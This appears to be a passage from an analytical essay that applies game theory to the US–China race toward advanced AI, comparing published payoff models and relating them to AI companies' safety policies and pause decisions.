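Suppose people learn that a lone racer is more dangerous than they had thought, while their estimate for a joint race stays the same. This might happen if they found that a project without a rival would be nearly as reckless as one in a race. A rise in c1 lowers T and S equally and leaves R and P unchanged. If c1 rises far enough, T falls below R, so a state no longer wants to race alone, and S falls below P, so a state no longer wants to yield. Which of these happens first determines which game replaces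 chicken.

| Harm from one racer (c1) | Two racers cause a harm of 3 | Two racers cause a harm of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Chicken | Chicken |
| 1 to 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| 2 to 3 | Stag hunt | Harmony |
| 3 to 5 | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

When c2 is 3, yielding to a racer stops being worthwhile once c1 passes 1, because the second racer then adds less than 2. Racing alone remains tempting until c1 passes 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c1 is between 1 and 2.

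When c2 is 5, a state no longer gains by racing alone but still does better to yield to a racer, so the game changes from chicken to harmony. A state facing a racer does better to race too only after c1 passes 3.

More generally, chicken becomes the prisoner's dilemma if c2 is between k and 2k, and harmony if c2 is above 2k. If c2 is below k, the game was never chicken, because the other state would want to join even if a lone racer posed no risk.

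Both columns end in a stag hunt. De Jaegher (2019), in *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, finds the same result in a model of cooperation between animals. One predator may be unable to catch larger prey, so hunting alone achieves less and joining a partner achieves more. In harsh enough conditions, two animals that would never have hunted together may do so, while two that would always have hunted may both stay at home. States are in a similar position when a lone racer is nearly as dangerous as two, because one state's restraint removes little of the harm unless the other also shows restraint.

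A more dangerous lone racer can make states more likely to race even before the game changes. In chicken's third equilibrium, where each state leaves its choice to chance, each races with probability

q = (k − c1) / (c2 − 2c1)

When c2 is 3, this probability is 67% if a lone racer is harmless (c1 = 0), 75% if c1 is 0.5, and 92% if c1 is 0.9. When c2 is 5, it falls from 40% with a harmless lone racer to 33% if c1 is 1 and 8% if c1 is 1.9. The extra danger mainly weakens the reason to yield in the first case and the reason to race in the second.

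Most warnings about AI don't separate the harm one racer does (c1) from the harm two do, and a government that believed them would probably raise both estimates together. Suppose two racers are always four times as harmful as one. As both harms grow from near zero, the game starts as a prisoner's dilemma, becomes chicken when c1 passes about 0.67, and becomes harmony when c1 passes 2. If two racers are only one and a half times as harmful as one, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when c1 passes 2 and harmony when c1 passes 4.

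So the same alarming news could make each government in one pair willing to yield to a racing rival, and each government in another pair willing to restrain itself only if its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh find a sequence like the second case in their analysis of a race between two firms. As the hazard rises, only racing is stable at first, then either racing or pacing, and finally only pacing.

If two racers are no more harmful than one, the game stays a stag hunt however high the harm goes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's AI matters, but its author agrees in a comment on the essay that harmony becomes a real possibility if the loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe. Such an AI makes c2 larger than c1.

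### Prizes that depend on what the rival does

The condition that c2 must be more than twice c1 depends on k being the same whether the rival races or holds back. In RAND's basic model, k must be the same because the states are alike, exactly one of them wins and the prizes are fixed. But the prizes might shrink if both race. For instance, Abraham and colleagues mention that hasty development might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows AI down.

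The paper's own extension of the model shows what difference this could make. There, AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round, and both countries collect returns on their ordinary AI work until it does. If the probability is 20%, they collect four rounds of returns on average. Suppose each country earns 1 per round, except that a backlash wipes out both countries' earnings if both race. Suppose also that k is 2 and that the loss from catastrophe is 1, whether one country races or both do.

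| | AGI and catastrophe | Returns before AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone (T) | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Both restrain (R) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Restrain alone (S) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Both race (P) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The totals put the outcomes in the same order as a game of chicken, even though a second racer makes catastrophe no more likely. A joint race is worst because it destroys ordinary business. Counting the lost earnings as part of c2 would make c2 equal to 5, and the doubling condition would work again, but c2 would no longer measure only catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that if a rival will race until AGI arrives, a country does better to race too.

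They also show that in a repeated game, countries can sustain restraint by each threatening to race for good if the other races. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual racing. In the backlash example, though, the threat is hard to believe, because a country that carried it out could expect a total of 5 from then on, compared with 7 if it yielded. These totals are the same whenever the threat is tested, since the prospects in this model are the same at the start of every round.

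### When catastrophe destroys the prize

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, catastrophe replaces the prize, because a state that has lost control of its AI would probably enjoy none of it. Subtracting a loss from the prize would assume that the winner still enjoys what remains.

The condition for chicken survives this change. Let p1 be the chance of catastrophe with one racer and p2 the chance with two. Let H be how much worse a catastrophe is for a state than joint restraint. The expected harms are then p1H and p2H, and the racing advantage shrinks to (1 − p1)k, because it is worth having only if the lone racer would not have ruined everyone. The game is chicken when

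p1H < (1 − p1)k < (p2 − p1)H

This again requires p2 to be more than twice p1. For example, let H be 20, with a 5% risk from one racer and a 20% risk from two. The harms are still 1 and 4, and the racing advantage falls only from 2 to 1.9. The payoffs are T = 6.9, R = 6, S = 3.1 and P = 2, so the game is still chicken.

The change matters more when the risk is high. If the risk is 95% whether one state races or both do, the game is a stag hunt, but a state whose rival races gains only 0.1 by racing too. At 100% it gains nothing, because both states are ruined whether or not it races.

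### States that differ

Two states may gain different amounts from racing. A state far ahead would probably win anyway, so racing might gain it only 1, while the state behind might gain 2. If one racer causes a harm of 1.5 to each state and two racers cause 3, a state that races always adds 1.5 to its own harm. The leader therefore holds back whatever its rival does, because it would gain only 1. The state behind always races, because its gain of 2 exceeds the added harm.

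One state restrains and the other races, as in a chicken equilibrium, but here the payoffs determine which state races, so threats and shows of resolve would achieve nothing. Roussel and colleagues find a situation like this in their model and call it "Subversion". De Jaegher calls the equivalent a free-rider game and traces it to the economist Mancur Olson's idea that the small can exploit the great.

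States may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one government accepts the driving story and puts the harm at 0 if one state races and 4 if both do, while the other thinks a single project is as dangerous as two and puts the harm at 3 in either case. Each knows what the other believes. The first government wants to race if its rival restrains and to restrain if its rival races. The second wants to do whatever the first does.

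No pair of definite choices is stable. If both governments restrain themselves, the first has an incentive to race. The second would then race too, which would lead the first to stop. The second would then stop as well, and the cycle would start again. In the only equilibrium, both governments choose at random. The first races a third of the time and the second races half the time, so both race together one time in six.

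## What published models assume about a lone racer

Two writers can agree on how valuable the prize is and how bad a catastrophe would be, yet describe different games because they disagree about who suffers when a lone racer fails. For example, in the numbers used earlier for RAND's model, joint restraint is worth 6 to each state, and racing brings an advantage of 2. Suppose a catastrophe causes an expected loss of 3 to each state it hits.

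| Who suffers the harm | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states, if either races | 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Stag hunt |
| Both states, but only if both race | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Chicken |
| Only a state that races | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Harmony |

If the harm were 1 instead of 3, every row would be a prisoner's dilemma. So people who think racing is fairly safe can agree that the game is a prisoner's dilemma without agreeing on whom a failure would hit. Once the harm exceeds the advantage of racing, they have to settle that question too.

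### Everyone suffers if the winner fails

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen on the forum LessWrong, replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but in the safety movement's view, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

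In Papenhausen's model, each side either builds a superintelligence or doesn't. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that builds alone is certain to win, and if both build, each has an even chance. The winner loses control of its AI with probability p, which costs both sides D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. The payoffs are

R = 0

T = (1 − p)W − pD

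S = −(1 − p)W − pD

P = −pD

Building alone is better than joint restraint only if p, the probability of doom, is below W / (W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Ash's 50% limit is correct only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

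| Chance of doom (W = 1, D = 9) | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −2.6 | −1.8 | Stag hunt |

Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or stop anyone from building one. In this model, as in RAND's, the chance of doom is therefore the same whether one side builds or both do, because only the winner's AI matters. This rules out chicken, and it also rules out harmony unless doom is certain.

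The 10% limit doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, since a side that builds alone can't lose the race. Papenhausen concludes that Ash's fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear does affect how much each side must trust the other. With a 20% chance of doom, a side does better to hold back if the chance of its rival building is below 56%. If losing were five times as bad, that threshold would fall to 29%. The fear of losing thus makes verification and assurance more difficult, and Papenhausen accepts that these are the hard part of any agreement.

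The essay's case for an agreement also depends on how people compare doom with winning. Papenhausen notes that AI company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and argues that by the companies' own estimates cooperation with China should be possible. But governments would have to make the agreement, and a 10% risk is enough to justify one only to someone who thinks doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

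One reader of the essay doubted that leaders would see it that way. A leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might think that building it quickly would let them live more or less forever instead of dying. If that leader considered winning as good as doom is bad, the limit would return to 50%.

Another reader proposed a game called "Doomsday", in which both sides are ruined if either builds AI. Papenhausen replied that this is a Harmony game, which requires doom to be certain unless the loser's misaligned AI is also dangerous.

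To work out where harmony would then begin, suppose the two projects fail independently, each with probability p. Suppose also that a misaligned AI on the losing side causes doom with probability r even if the winner's AI is aligned. A side facing a builder then does better to hold back when p is above W / (rD). With doom nine times as bad as winning is good, the results are:

| Chance that the loser's misaligned AI causes doom (r) | Stag hunt | Harmony |
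|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 10% | Only at 100% |
| 50% | 10% to 22% | Above 22% |
| 100% | 10% to 11% | Above 11% |

Chicken still doesn't appear. Any risk high enough to make yielding worthwhile is also high enough to remove the temptation to build alone.

### A careful state that might still win

Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when somebody builds superintelligence, so only the winner's precautions matter. But pausing in their model means prioritizing safety, and a state that does so can still beat a racer by building a perfectly safe superintelligence first.

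A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. The state that loses a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is now the winner's advantage, so a W of 1 means that the winner takes everything. A state that pauses has a safety level, s, of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which is a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A further quantity, σ, stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The more uncertainty there is, the less a racer gains from its extra speed. If two equally capable states make different choices, the racer wins with probability

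1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − s)/σ))

With σ at 0.1, a lone racer has about an 82% chance of winning. A win by a racer has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the risk from a lone racer is about 12.3%. If both race, one of them is sure to win, and the risk is 15%.

The second racer adds only 2.7 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, all of it from giving up its own 18% chance of winning with a safe system. Its rival doesn't become any less careful, because the model fixes a racing state's safety level at 0.85.

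With a winner's advantage of 1, the payoffs for equal states are

R = 0.5

T = 0.6949 − 0.1226C

S = 0.1824 − 0.1226C

P = 0.425 − 0.15C

A state stops wanting to race when C passes about 1.59 if its rival pauses, or about 8.86 if its rival races.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | T | R | S | P | Game | Roussel and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma | Preemption |
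| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Stag hunt | Trust |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Harmony | Safe Harmony |

The game would be chicken only if C were both below 1.59 and above 8.86, which is impossible. Other settings wouldn't make it chicken either, because chicken requires one racer to be less than half as dangerous as two. Between equal states, a lone racer wins at least half the time and brings the full 15% risk whenever it wins, so it is always at least half as dangerous as two.

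Papenhausen's example looks more alarming than these thresholds only because the two models measure from different starting points. Papenhausen measures outcomes from a world in which nobody builds, while Roussel and colleagues measure from total defeat. A catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good on Papenhausen's scale has a C of 4 on theirs. With that value and a 15% risk, both models give a stag hunt. The models differ once C passes 8.86, or about 19 times on Papenhausen's scale. Above that, the extra 2.7 points of danger make a state yield in Roussel and colleagues' model, while builders in Papenhausen's model keep building.

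The thresholds also depend on the other settings. If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to 0.76 and 2.16. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7 while σ stays at 0.1, they fall to 0.81 and 5.91.

Roussel and colleagues' fourth world, Subversion, resembles a game of chicken but arises between unequal states. With a capability gap of 0.2 and the original settings, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds 1.35, because it would probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until C exceeds 3.56, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. So if C is 2, the leader pauses, the laggard races, and the risk of catastrophe is 5.7%.

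Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation of their model that a state that lost the race might still build its own superintelligence, which would change both the risk and the choices, perhaps substantially. Suppose every racing state finishes its system, even if it loses, and each system has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. One racer then creates a 15% risk and two create nearly 28%. The thresholds become 1.30 and 1.62, so harmony begins at 1.62 instead of 8.86 and the stag hunt almost disappears. Under the original assumption, a government that thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as the model's unit should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too, but under the new one it should pause whatever its rival does.

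Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control as a worse outcome than they once did. They point to a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories calling for a six-month pause, to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain, and to the AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but little evidence of what value any government would give C, which compares a catastrophe with the value of winning. Signing a declaration also requires a government to give up far less than pausing would.

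### Marking down only the joint race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing and revise it into a stag hunt. They say readers should give much weight only to the order of the payoffs, not to their exact values.

| Reason for the change | T | R | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
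| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may be unable to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation and deterrence improve joint restraint | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The second row adds the danger of catastrophe, but lowers the payoff only when both sides race. Yet the dangers listed in the paper include a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a gradual transfer of power to machines, and a single project could cause any of these. According to the paper, most of the risks are already present when only one's adversary is racing. If so, the danger should also lower T and S, the payoffs to the racer and the non-racer when only one side races.

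A consistent adjustment would subtract a lone racer's share of the harm from its payoff. The table below compares the two ways of counting, using the original payoffs and assuming that "most" means four fifths.

| Harm from a joint race | If a lone racer does no harm | If a lone racer does four fifths as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T 4, R 3, S 0, P 1: prisoner's dilemma | T 3.2, R 3, S −0.8, P 1: prisoner's dilemma |
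| 3 | T 4, R 3, S 0, P −1: chicken | T 1.6, R 3, S −2.4, P −1: stag hunt |
| 12 | T 4, R 3, S 0, P −10: chicken | T −5.6, R 3, S −9.6, P −10: harmony |

The paper sets the harm at 1, and at that value the method makes no difference to the game. But it also says in a footnote that extinction might be substantially worse than an adversary's domination, a point it otherwise sets aside. If it had included this by lowering P to −1 instead of 1, its second table would have been a game of chicken. The advice to a state facing a racer would then have changed from racing to yielding, only because S leaves out the lone racer's failures.

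The consistent method supports their conclusion better than their own does. A harm above 1.25 turns the original prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, without any appeal to cooperation or doubts about domination. In their version, T and R are equal in the third table, so the game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise R from 3 to 5. A reader who doubts that rivals could gain that much from cooperating has no reason to accept the increase.

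Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a lone racer's failures when they explain why T should fall from 4 to 3. A state has to stay in control of its AI to dominate anyone, and they argue that very rapid progress makes this less likely. They also doubt that a small lead would be decisive, since a rival could steal or sabotage the leading system. But S stays at 0 here too. The state that held back is in more danger if the leader might lose control, and in less danger if the leader might fail to dominate. These effects offset each other, so 0 might be about right, but that needs an argument.

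The payoff S matters most in a later section of the paper, which considers the objection that if a rival is already racing, most of the danger exists anyway, so joining in adds only a little risk and makes the rival less likely to dominate. This is RAND's reason for racing against a racer, and it is consistent with the paper's four tables, which all rank P above S. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think that certainty is unrealistic, because a state's own choice affects what its rival does. This reply does not dispute the objection's ranking of P above S.

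### When only the reckless developer pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) builds its main model on the assumption that a company that releases a faulty product may ruin itself and leave its competitors unharmed. Two developers race over several rounds towards a large prize and share smaller earnings along the way. A safe developer pays for precautions, while an unsafe developer skips them and moves s times as fast. But with probability p, an unsafe developer suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

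If the prize is close and very large, the smaller earnings hardly matter. The average payoffs per round, as a fraction of the prize divided by the number of rounds that safe development takes, are then roughly

R = 1/2

T = s(1 − p)

S = 0

P = s(1 − p)/2

If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the game is deadlock when the risk of a setback is below 33%, because each developer prefers both racing to both holding back. It is a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 67%, a stag hunt above that, and harmony only when a setback is almost certain.

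The harm at the start of this section, which fell only on racers, produced harmony much more easily than Han and colleagues' setback does, because their setback can only take away what a developer has won. A safe developer with an unsafe rival wins almost nothing, so racing is better even if it offers only a small chance of keeping the prize. For a state that could lose its existing wealth or its population, a setback might well be worse than coming second.

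Han and colleagues simulate a population in which developers copy whoever is doing well, and they sort their results into three zones rather than into these games. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and is also best for the group. Between 33% and 78%, it spreads even though everyone would do better with safe development. Above 78%, safe development spreads. The upper boundary is higher than 67% because in a stag hunt a developer also risks meeting an unsafe rival. At 78%, safe and unsafe development do equally well against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

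The paper also examines setbacks that hit both developers, and reports that they leave the results unchanged when the prize is close. But in this model, a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left for a shared setback to destroy, so the result doesn't carry over to a catastrophe that kills the population of a state that held back.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should leave unsafe development alone when the risk is below 33%, because faster innovation makes up for the occasional setback. That may be reasonable if a failure costs a company its earnings, but few people would accept the same advice for a 30% risk of human extinction.

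When the prize is far off, the smaller earnings determine what kind of game it is, and the same payoffs can even produce a game of chicken. Suppose the race takes a million rounds, unsafe developers have a 50% risk of a setback, and in each round there is a 16% chance that customers find out about unsafe work and refuse to buy. With Han and colleagues' other settings, T is 1.016, R is 1.005, S is 0.984 and P is 0.978. A safe developer does fairly well against an unsafe one because it gets all the custom whenever its rival is found out. The game stays chicken only while the risk of a setback is between about 49.7% and 50.5%, so this is a curiosity, but it shows that chicken can arise without a catastrophe that requires both developers to race, or any catastrophe at all.

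### The models side by side

RAND has since published a different model of the race between the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries either cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. In the last version, existential and systemic risks accumulate, which could give the countries a reason to cooperate to prevent the technology from spreading.

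Those accumulating risks include misalignment, misuse and proliferation, which differ in how many developers they require. One project can build a misaligned AI, whereas proliferation by definition gets worse as more states or groups acquire the technology. The combined risk can explain why both countries would prefer joint restraint, but whether either should restrain itself alone depends on how much of that risk one country could cause without the other.

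Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, as Papenhausen does, but they count a different set of harms, which includes great-power war and damage to democracy as well as loss of control.

The models by RAND, Papenhausen, and Roussel and colleagues assume that a racer is just as careless when its rival holds back as when its rival races. This assumption, which Armstrong and colleagues don't make, does much to rule out a game of chicken.

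| Model | Whom a lone racer's failure hits | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| RAND (Abraham and colleagues) | Both states, as badly as if both raced | Prisoner's dilemma, or stag hunt if the harm exceeds the racing advantage |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Both sides, with the same probability as if both built | Prisoner's dilemma at low risk, stag hunt at higher risk |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | Both states, with a slightly lower probability than if both raced | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, then harmony as the cost rises |
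| Roussel and colleagues, unequal states | Both states | Can also be Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Both states in the text, but the danger lowers only the joint-race payoff in the tables | Prisoner's dilemma, revised to a stag hunt |
| Han and colleagues, prize close | Only the unsafe developer in the main model | Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, then harmony as the risk rises |
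| Root | Risks accumulate from misalignment, misuse and proliferation | Prisoner's dilemma, with possible cooperation once these risks count |

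## What restraint is worth when the rival's failure reaches you

A state that holds back gives up the prize, and may seem to gain nothing in return if its rival's AI can ruin it anyway. David Tan, a finance scholar, makes this argument mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He concludes that two rational states may each be willing to deploy an AI they expect to do them more harm than good, and that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not deter them.

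### How the cost of ruin cancels out

In Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deploying costs the leader I. With probability a, the AI is aligned and yields a prize worth V. If it is misaligned, both states suffer ruin, which costs each of them D. The follower's share, f, is the fraction of the prize that the follower gets if the AI is aligned. Tan expects f to be close to zero, because he thinks AGI would let the leader dominate in every field. The payoffs are

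Leader = (1 − f)aV − (1 − a)D − I

Follower = faV − (1 − a)D

Both payoffs include the same expected loss from ruin, (1 − a)D. When a state compares leading with following, this loss cancels out, and the state prefers to lead if V is above

I / [(1 − 2f)a]

The loss does not cancel out when the state compares deploying with a world in which nobody deploys and both states get zero. By that standard, deploying is worthwhile only if V is above

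[I + (1 − a)D] / [(1 − f)a]

Suppose the AI has an even chance of being aligned, deploying costs 1 and the follower gets no share.

| Cost of ruin | Prize that triggers deployment | Prize that justifies deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 |

Tan calls the gap between the two prizes the "suicide region". If the prize is 6 and ruin costs 10, a state that deploys expects to lose 3. But it expects to lose 5 if its rival deploys instead, so it tries to deploy first. A higher cost of ruin widens the gap without changing the trigger.

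In a plainer version of the argument, written for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, states race because they see defeat as worse than a high chance of catastrophe. The model doesn't need that assumption. With no follower's share, a state whose rival succeeds gets zero, the same as if nobody had deployed, so defeat involves no loss. The state still deploys, because waiting would not protect it from ruin.

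Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Let a now be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them. A state that waits survives and gets zero, so it should strike only if the prize is above [I + (1 − a)D] / a, which is 12 or 102 with the numbers in the table. A first strike becomes less attractive as the destruction a nuclear war would cause increases.

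These are the same prizes that would justify deploying AGI. The two cases differ only in that Tan assumes that if a state waits, the peace continues in the nuclear case but the rival deploys in the AI case.

### If the rival might also wait

Tan defends this assumption by pointing out that his model begins when the race is already under way, so the rival accelerates by default. In RAND's model, the countries choose whether to race.

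But the suicide region looks different once joint restraint is possible. In the letters used earlier, T is the leader's payoff, S is the follower's, and R is zero because nobody deploys. If both states try to deploy at once, suppose each has an even chance of becoming the leader, so that P is the average of T and S. With a ruin cost of 10, the payoffs are:

| Prize | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
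| 6 | −3 | 0 | −5 | −4 | Stag hunt |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | −5 | −1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 9 | 0 | −5 | 2 | Deadlock |

For every prize in the suicide region, from 2 to 12, the game is a stag hunt, so it has a good equilibrium as well as the bad one Tan describes.

In the stag hunt, the loss from ruin affects the decision unless the rival is certain to deploy. With a prize of 6 and a loss of 10 from ruin, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to deploy. If the loss is 100, that threshold rises to 98%.

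Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He is right about the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a pause can work without changing the payoffs, but only if each state believes the other will keep to it.

He also predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of human extinction, would do little to slow the race. People might conclude that ruin would be worse than they had thought, but the cost of ruin cancels out. Yet if the prize is 16 and a warning shot raises the estimated cost of ruin from 10 to 20, the prize needed to justify deploying while the rival waits rises from 12 to 22. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt. A state would still deploy if its rival did, but an agreement could become possible.

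### If one state is safer than the other

The ruin term also cancels only if ruin is equally likely whoever deploys. Tan relaxes this assumption himself. Let a be the chance that a state's own AI would be aligned, and let b be the chance that its rival's would be. With no follower's share, the advantage of leading is

aV − I + (a − b)D

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". A state that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to deploy, because it believes it would reduce the risk to everyone, itself included. The prize that triggers deployment becomes

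[I − (a − b)D] / a

Tan considers only states that think they are safer, but the same equation applies to states that think they are less safe. In the table below, the state's own AI still has a 50% chance of being aligned, and deploying it subtracts 1 from the state's payoff.

| Chance that the rival's AI is aligned | Trigger if ruin costs 10 | Trigger if ruin costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2 | −38 |
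| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 6 | 42 |

A negative trigger means the state would deploy even if the prize were worthless. In the last row, the state thinks its rival is safer, and it is more willing to wait when ruin would be worse.

A rival might be safer because it takes longer. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment after a time τ spent on safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is how fast researchers learn. If the chance is 50% now, it will be 75% after the same amount of time again. If a state could either deploy now or let its rival go first after that extra research, the trigger would be 7 when the loss from ruin is 10 and 52 when it is 100. A state's restraint can therefore be worth a great deal if the rival responds by slowing down, even if the rival still wins.

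Each state may think that it is the safer one. If each puts its own chance of avoiding catastrophe at 50% and the other's at 30%, both will race to stop the other from getting there first. At least one of them must be wrong, and the one that most overrates its own precautions has the strongest motive to go first. Tan connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. A warning shot would then speed up the race, because the saviour premium grows with the harm ruin would cause.

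### What AI companies promise about their rivals

AI companies face a version of the same problem when they decide how strict their safety rules should be. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against severe harm. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause attracted criticism.

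The check on overall risk resembles the test for joining a racer, which depends on how much harm the second racer adds (c2 − c1). If another company's system already gives criminals everything they need, a similar system from OpenAI may add little harm. But people may lose control of a second system in a different way, and the first company's carelessness would be a poor reason for the second company to take less care.

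OpenAI may not keep the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after the Hugging Face breach and signs that an upcoming model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the company's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that approach. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it does not lead its competitors. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

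Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits Anthropic to following those recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is how a player behaves in a stag hunt, and the approach depends on being able to check what the others are doing.

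Anthropic's reason goes further than Tan's cancellation. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Restraint would then make the world more dangerous. This is possible, but only if a careful developer prevents more harm than its own systems and the extra competition cause. Every developer may also be tempted to assume that it is the careful one. Anthropic says the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

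Tan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as someone who thinks his organisation must get ahead to make AI safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says his "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them. He denies that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

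Both companies have recently held back to some extent without waiting for the other. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future ones. Amodei said the delay could grow (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

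OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with a race in which a short delay loses everything. Tan's follower gets almost nothing however close behind it was, but a real company can wait two weeks and still have customers. The delays may also be too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day pledge inadequate. He illustrates the problem with six generations of models, over which the waits would add up to only 84 days. He compares the company to a car driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and says that it should stop. In his picture,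 unlike Russell's, a single car is enough to cause a disaster.

Governments could reduce what companies lose by being cautious. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, though OpenAI does not specify the first threshold.

Tan proposes that a developer should deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if the AI is unsafe. The follower would not pay this deposit, so its cost wouldn't cancel out. In the example where each side loses 10 from ruin and a rival follower gets no share, a deposit of 4 would raise the trigger from 2 to 6. To make the developer take full account of the harm to both sides, the deposit would need to be 20, twice each side's loss.

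Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and that the deposit would work best against survivable disasters. The deposit also requires an authority that can collect the money, and no authority has that power over the United States and China.

### Sabotage as a third choice

The case for racing against a racer is weaker if a state can sabotage its rival's project instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which IAPS summarises, that great powers will use cyberattacks, or even physical attacks on data centres and power supplies, to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) and think states should try to make it stable.

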